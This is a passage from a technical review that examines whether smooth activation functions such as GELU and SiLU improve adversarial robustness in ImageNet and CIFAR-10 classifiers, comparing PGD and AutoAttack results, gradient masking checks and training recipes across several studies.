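| GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% | 61.84% | 30.58% |

With PGD-3, GELU improves robustness by 1.0 points and SiLU by 1.8. With the gradient penalty, the gains are 23.2 and 23.8 points, and the ReLU network barely learns to classify clean images.

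The penalty can come close to adversarial training when the activation suits it. On a Swin transformer it reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 56.12% for PGD-3 training, with slightly higher clean accuracy and 63% of the computing time per batch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked that this robustness was not an artifact of misleading gradients. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. Attacking the penalized transformer directly with PGD-100 reduced its accuracy to 54%, while perturbations computed on the adversarially trained transformer reduced it only to 63.59%. The direct attack should have been the weaker of the two if the penalized transformer's gradients were misleading.

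### Why the gradient penalty needs a second derivative

The penalty contains a gradient, so the weight update has to differentiate a gradient. A network with a single pixel $x$ and one hidden layer shows where the activation's second derivative comes in. With $z_j=w_jx+b_j$ and output $f=\sum_j v_j\sigma(z_j)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel is

$$G=L'(f)\,f'(x),\qquad f'(x)=\sum_j v_jw_j\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

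To make $G$ smaller, training needs to know how it depends on each parameter. For the bias $b_j$,

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial b_j}=L''(f)\,v_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,f'(x)+L'(f)\,v_jw_j\,\sigma''(z_j).$$

The first term describes how the bias changes the sensitivity of the loss to the output, and the second describes how the bias changes the slope of the output. For ReLU, the second term is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined.

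Suppose a ReLU unit has an input of 0.01. Lowering its bias by 0.02 would switch it off and remove its contribution, $v_jw_j$, from the output's slope, but the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero. For SiLU, $\sigma''$ is about 0.5 at the same input, so the gradient reflects the bias's effect on the slope. In a ReLU network, the penalty's gradient still includes the effect of shrinking the weights of active units, which also reduces the slope. But it omits the effect of units switching on and off, and the penalty jumps when they switch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that Taylor's theorem need not hold for a ReLU network's penalty, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower it.

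Ordinary adversarial training computes the perturbation first and then treats it as a constant during the weight update, so it needs only $\sigma'$ and avoids the problem. The 23-point gain therefore shows how much smoothness matters when training differentiates a gradient, and it can't be used to predict the gain in adversarial training.

How badly ReLU failed may also depend on the settings. All three networks used the same training recipe and penalty weight, and a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better. Even the smooth networks failed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes.

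### Comparing the 1.8-point and 9.3-point gains

SiLU gained 9.3 points on a ResNet-50 with one attack step and 1.8 with three. The gain would shrink like this if extra steps had the same effect as a smooth activation, but the two experiments differ in much more than the attack.

Xie and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent and no regularization except weight decay. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from weights trained with ReLU, so the GELU and SiLU networks had three epochs plus the 50-epoch main run to adapt. The main run used a different optimizer, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. They also froze the batch normalization statistics to isolate the effect of the activation, which could itself have changed the size of the gain. Pang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that softplus gained about 1.4 points under TRADES whichever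 set of statistics the attack used, but they did not freeze the statistics throughout training.

The test attacks also differ, with the earlier figures coming from PGD-200 and the later ones from AutoAttack. The short recipe seems to have produced less robustness than was possible, since a publicly available adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 34.96% under AutoAttack in the same paper, more than any of the three networks.

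The individual scores fit the weak-attack explanation less well than the gains do. If three steps had fixed ReLU's problem, the ReLU network's score should have risen to SiLU's level. But it was about the same in both studies (33.0% and 31.60%), while SiLU's fell from 42.3% to 33.40%. AutoAttack's greater strength explains part of that fall, but it should lower the ReLU score too.

The training recipe can also change the gain when the number of attack steps stays the same. SiLU gained only 3.5 points when Peng and colleagues used single-step training on ImageNet. A controlled test would train ReLU and SiLU from scratch with one, two, three and ten steps under the same recipe. Xie and colleagues tried a second step only with ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used three steps throughout.

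The number of attack steps predicts the gain poorly on CIFAR-10 too. Softplus gained 2.9 points in Qin and colleagues' 15-step training, while SiLU did worse than ReLU in Xie and colleagues' single-step training.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead the attack to harmful perturbations that exist, so the network looks more robust than it is. In one extreme example, a network with catastrophic overfitting had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Milder masking can remain even after training with many attack steps. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images, and its accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under stronger attacks. This difference is larger than SiLU's gain on ImageNet, so that gain should be properly checked for masking.

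Xie and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 with SiLU in several ways. The first was to give PGD more steps.

| PGD steps in the test | Robust accuracy, SiLU |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48.7% |
| 10 | 43.7% |
| 50 | 42.7% |
| 200 | 42.3% |

Increasing PGD from 50 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the attack had nearly converged. Raising the perturbation limit to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack defeated the network completely. If the gradients had been useless, the attack would have kept failing at large limits. Plots of the loss around a randomly chosen image showed a much smoother surface with SiLU than with ReLU.

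These checks rule out crude masking but not the subtler failures of PGD that AutoAttack was designed to catch, because Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet figures all come from PGD. They released the models so that others could test them.

Evidence from other networks makes it unlikely that masking explains the whole 9.3-point gain on ImageNet. That would require a stronger attack to lower the SiLU network's accuracy by 9.3 points more than the ReLU network's. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, moving from the untargeted to the MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained ReLU network by 5.45 points and that of the softplus network by 5.47, so the weaker attack overstated the robustness of both by about the same amount. SiLU also kept its small lead under AutoAttack in the ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

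A smaller distortion of the robustness score is harder to rule out. *Curvature Tuning* (2025) smooths the activations of an already trained network without changing its weights. With softplus, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11.17% to 14.47% under a per-pixel perturbation limit. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and did not change on images with ordinary corruptions. The modified network may be slightly more robust, or the attack may be slightly worse at finding perturbations that fool it. In both cases, changing the activation can raise a robustness score by about three points without retraining, which is more than most of the gains measured on CIFAR-10.

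## ImageNet results and what they say about the activation function

SiLU's 9.3-point gain over ReLU on ImageNet was measured on one network, a ResNet-50, and only with PGD tests. Xie and colleagues also trained much larger networks, where the gain was about half as large. Later researchers repeated the ResNet-50 comparison with other training recipes and found gains of one to nine points. The networks that now lead on ImageNet use GELU, but they differ from older ReLU networks in so many other ways that their lead is weak evidence about the activation function.

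### Larger networks

To test whether the gain holds in larger networks, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-152, which is deeper and wider than a ResNet-50, on higher-resolution images.

| Robust accuracy (PGD) | ReLU | SiLU | Gain from SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-152, higher resolution | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Gain from the larger network | 13.3 | 8.9 | |

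The ResNeXt-152 with SiLU is 18.2 points more robust than the ResNet-50 with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with SiLU accounts for 9.3 of those points if measured in the ResNet-50, but only 4.9 if measured in the ResNeXt-152. SiLU also removed a smaller share of the errors under attack in the larger network, 9% compared with 14% in the ResNet-50. Pang et al. and Singla et al. also found smaller gains in larger networks on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet comparison, depth, width and resolution changed together, so any of them could be responsible for the smaller gain.

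The paper's best-known result is an EfficientNet-L1 with 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy. The previous best was 72.7% and 47.0%, from the ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues trained with their linearity penalty. The 11.6-point difference in robustness does not measure the effect of SiLU, because the two networks have different architectures and training methods. The EfficientNet also used data augmentation and weight averaging, which the ResNet-50 comparison did not use. EfficientNet uses SiLU by default, so Xie and colleagues did not have to replace its activation. The ResNet-152 probably had a smooth activation too, because of the linearity penalty. If so, switching from ReLU to a smooth function explains none of the difference.

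Xie and colleagues revised the paper and submitted it to ICLR 2023 as *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale*. The original proposed smooth adversarial training as a method, while the revision presents a study of activation functions focused explicitly on ImageNet. They acknowledge in the abstract that smooth functions had already improved ordinary accuracy. The narrower focus makes the claim easier to defend, since the CIFAR-10 results were mixed. They still argue that ReLU weakens adversarial training "due to its non-smooth nature", and the headline figures are the same, including the margin over the 2020 record. The abstract does not mention activation curvature, which Singla and colleagues had proposed as the explanation in 2021.

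### GELU in a ResNet-50, tested with AutoAttack

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) wanted a fair comparison between a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use GELU, so the activation function could have caused part of any difference. To check this, they trained the ResNet-50 with ReLU and with GELU.

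The researchers, who included Xie, closely followed the 2020 recipe. They trained for 100 epochs with PGD-1 at a limit of 4/255, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that fell in steps and no regularization except weight decay. They tested both networks on all 50,000 validation images.

| Test | ReLU | GELU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.77% | 67.38% | 0.61 |
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
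| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

GELU's gain over ReLU grows as the attack gets stronger. Moving from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers the ReLU network's accuracy by 5.9 points and the GELU network's by 4.8, so PGD overestimates ReLU's robustness slightly more. If GELU merely made PGD fail, the gain would have shrunk under AutoAttack. This result is the best evidence that gradient masking did not produce the large gains on ImageNet, although it concerns GELU and not SiLU.

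PGD also converges faster on the GELU network. Going from 5 to 100 steps lowers the GELU network's accuracy by 3.7 points and the ReLU network's by 6.4. A few steps therefore find a larger share of the harmful perturbations when the activation is GELU, as expected from the argument about the inner step. This comparison doesn't show whether the continuous derivative or a less curved loss is the reason.

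With GELU, the ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S, a transformer that scored 35.50% under AutoAttack. The rest of the transformer's training recipe worked poorly on the ResNet-50. Training collapsed with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and became unstable with strong data augmentation.

In the opposite experiment, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimizer and without strong augmentation, and its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. Changing the recipe lowered accuracy by about as much as GELU raised it in the ResNet-50, and left DeiT-S, which uses GELU, slightly below the ResNet-50 with ReLU.

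### A shorter recipe and a smaller gain

Peng and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack, but for only about 15 epochs and with a learning rate that rises and then falls. They tested with PGD-10. Their main paper gives results at the usual limit of 4/255, and the supplement, *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, adds results at 2/255 and 8/255. PReLU in the table is LeakyReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs.

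| Activation | Clean | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 42.81% | 30.59% | 12.62% |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 42.52% | 30.38% | 12.76% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 45.05% | 33.12% | 14.80% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 46.21% | 34.07% | 14.68% |
| Parametric Swish | 56.38% | 44.90% | 33.76% | 15.40% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 44.44% | 32.22% | 13.71% |

All four smooth functions beat ReLU at every limit, while PReLU performed about the same as ReLU. PReLU can pass gradient through inactive units and respond to negative inputs, but neither property helped here. This agrees with the SmoothReLU experiment.

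Peng and colleagues recommend plain SiLU over parametric Swish, but the evidence for this is weaker than their recommendation suggests. SiLU leads by only 0.31 points at 4/255, about twice the standard deviation between runs of the ReLU network, and parametric Swish leads by 0.72 points at 8/255. SiLU's clean accuracy is 1.81 points higher, which is a stronger reason to prefer it.

The GELU results can be compared directly with those of Bai and colleagues, because both groups used a ResNet-50, a single-step training attack and PGD-10 for testing. GELU outperformed ReLU by 6.79 points with the longer recipe and 2.53 with the shorter one. The longer recipe improved the ReLU network by 3.6 points and the GELU network by 7.9. The most obvious difference between the recipes is training length, but their learning-rate schedules also differ, and no experiment separates the two effects.

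Unsuitable weight decay is a less likely reason for the smaller gain. Huang and colleagues found it crucial for smooth functions to exclude batch normalization's gains and shifts from weight decay, and Peng considers this exclusion correct. The supplement also reports no catastrophic overfitting, so SiLU's gain did not come from preventing it.

Peng and colleagues then tested SiLU in an improved ResNet-50. They changed the depth and width of its stages, altered the first layers, and added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. Their last change was to replace ReLU with SiLU. They trained each version three times.

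| Cumulative change | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 30.59% | – |
| New depth and width | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| New first layers | 34.90% | 1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.65% | 3.22 |

SiLU provides 3.22 points of the total 9.06-point improvement, or about a third. It added a similar 3.48 points to the unmodified ResNet-50, so the activation and the architecture contribute almost independently here. But in the ResNeXt-152 experiment, SiLU's gain fell by nearly half. The improved ResNet-50 has about as many weights as the original, whereas the ResNeXt-152 has many more, which supports the view that network size caused the drop.

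With multi-step training, the improved ResNet-50 scored 44.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for the ordinary one. The 9.18-point gain is the combined effect of all four changes. SiLU's one-third share of the gain under single-step training may not carry over to a stronger training attack.

### How much extra attack steps help GELU networks

These AutoAttack scores help show whether smooth activations mainly compensate for a weak training attack. The ReLU network that Bai and colleagues trained with one step scored 26.41%, but ReLU ResNet-50s trained with more steps do much better. One reached the 34.96% just mentioned. A table in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists another, trained with three steps, at 33.18%, and the GELU network that Bai and colleagues trained with one step at 35.54%.

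Replacing ReLU therefore seems to help about as much as adding two attack steps, while using about half the compute per training iteration. For someone with a fixed compute budget, this may be the most useful property of a smooth activation.

Networks with GELU also gain little from extra steps. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, with one step and with two steps of an adaptive form of PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points.

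*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a vision transformer trained first at low resolution and then fine-tuned briefly at full resolution. Using one, two or three attack steps in the low-resolution stage gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% accuracy under PGD-20. Using one, two or three steps during fine-tuning gave 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%.

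Extra attack steps add one or two points for these GELU networks, while the multi-step ReLU networks score seven to nine points higher than the single-step one. This pattern fits the claim that ReLU makes a single-step attack unreliable, but it does not prove it, because the ReLU networks come from different laboratories with different recipes. Something else in the multi-step recipes probably helped too, since a second step alone added only 0.6 points to the ReLU network of Xie and colleagues.

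If a second and third attack step added one or two points to the GELU ResNet-50, it would lead the ReLU networks trained with multiple steps by roughly two to four points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured slightly smaller gains in their matched comparison with PGD-3, 1.0 points for GELU and 1.8 for SiLU.

### The leading ImageNet models

The ImageNet leaderboard has changed little since 2024. The top model in Bunzel's compilation is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with an added component called MeanSparse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still treated the ordinary Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as state of the art. These two models scored 62.3% and 60.1% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. Both architectures use GELU.

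The leader's score of 62.12% may be a little too high. MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which creates a flat stretch that blocks the gradient much as an inactive ReLU unit does. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lowered a MeanSparse model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% after testing it with PGD attacks that replace the blocking component's derivative with another. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of substitution in their backward-pass experiment. The corrected score is below the 73.71% of the WRN-94-16 that the model was built on.

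The highest ImageNet score, which Bunzel's compilation does not include, is 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Wang and colleagues achieved it with ViT-g, a vision transformer with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. They used PGD-1 for most of the training and PGD-3 at the end, and a separate network converted the captions into training targets. Standard vision transformers use GELU, so this record was also set with a smooth activation. Xie was again one of the researchers, but this time they studied the effects of scale, image resolution and attack strength, not of the activation.

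### GELU and the changes that came with it

Vision transformers inherited GELU from language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and ConvNeXt inherited it from vision transformers. The designers of these networks did not choose GELU to resist attacks, and they made other changes at the same time.

Reznik and colleagues compared four networks adversarially trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. The ResNet-101 scored 42.2% under AutoAttack, 20.1 points less than Swin-L. But Swin-L has more than four times as many weights and was trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation, whereas the ResNet-101 had a shorter run with stochastic gradient descent. ViT-B, which used GELU and the same general recipe as Swin-L, scored 49.7%, so two networks with the same activation and similar training can still differ by 12.6 points.

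Singh and colleagues measured several of these changes separately on a ConvNeXt-T that used GELU throughout. They used two-step training at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

| Cumulative change in training | Clean | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, simple augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Initial weights from ordinary ImageNet training | 69.4% | 41.6% |
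| Heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% |

Training alone adds 11.5 points, more than any of the gains from replacing ReLU. The changes also depend on each other. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation from random initial weights, training failed. A researcher who made only one of these changes to a ReLU network might therefore see no benefit and wrongly blame the activation function.

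Unsuitable training can cancel any advantage of GELU. Peng and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T, which uses GELU, with single-step adversarial training and a recipe designed for ResNets. It reached only 10.51% accuracy under PGD-10, about a third of the ReLU ResNet-50's score. They attribute such results to differences in optimizer, learning rate and augmentation.

The architecture adds further complications. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization, which rescales features with statistics from each image alone, so there is no choice between batch and stored statistics. Singh and colleagues also replaced ConvNeXt's first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with two overlapping convolutions. Layer normalization and GELU follow each convolution, whereas no activation follows the original first layer. The new design raised robustness by 0.5 points in the basic recipe and 0.9 in the full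 one. This gain can't be credited to GELU, because the convolutions and normalization changed with it.

Singh and colleagues did not compare GELU with ReLU. They cite the 2020 result as established for ImageNet and describe later studies by Gowal and colleagues and Pang and colleagues as confirming it on CIFAR-10. That description is generous, because the two studies found gains of about one point at most in wide networks.

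The ResNet-50 results cannot be used to predict the effect of changing the activation function in a ConvNeXt. A ResNet-50 has three activations in each block and a ConvNeXt has only one, so the change affects fewer of the ConvNeXt's layers. The number of activations also affects robustness. When Peng and colleagues removed two of the three ReLUs from each ResNet-50 block, average robust accuracy fell to 24.84%, a loss larger than the gain from any smooth function they tested.

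A direct test would be to train one ConvNeXt-T with ReLU and another with GELU, both using the full recipe. The ReLU version would need its own ordinary training first, because a network trained with one activation may not work with another, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found. Starting both from the published GELU weights would therefore put ReLU at a disadvantage. The 50-epoch recipe would be enough for a first comparison, since it brings the GELU network to 46.5%.
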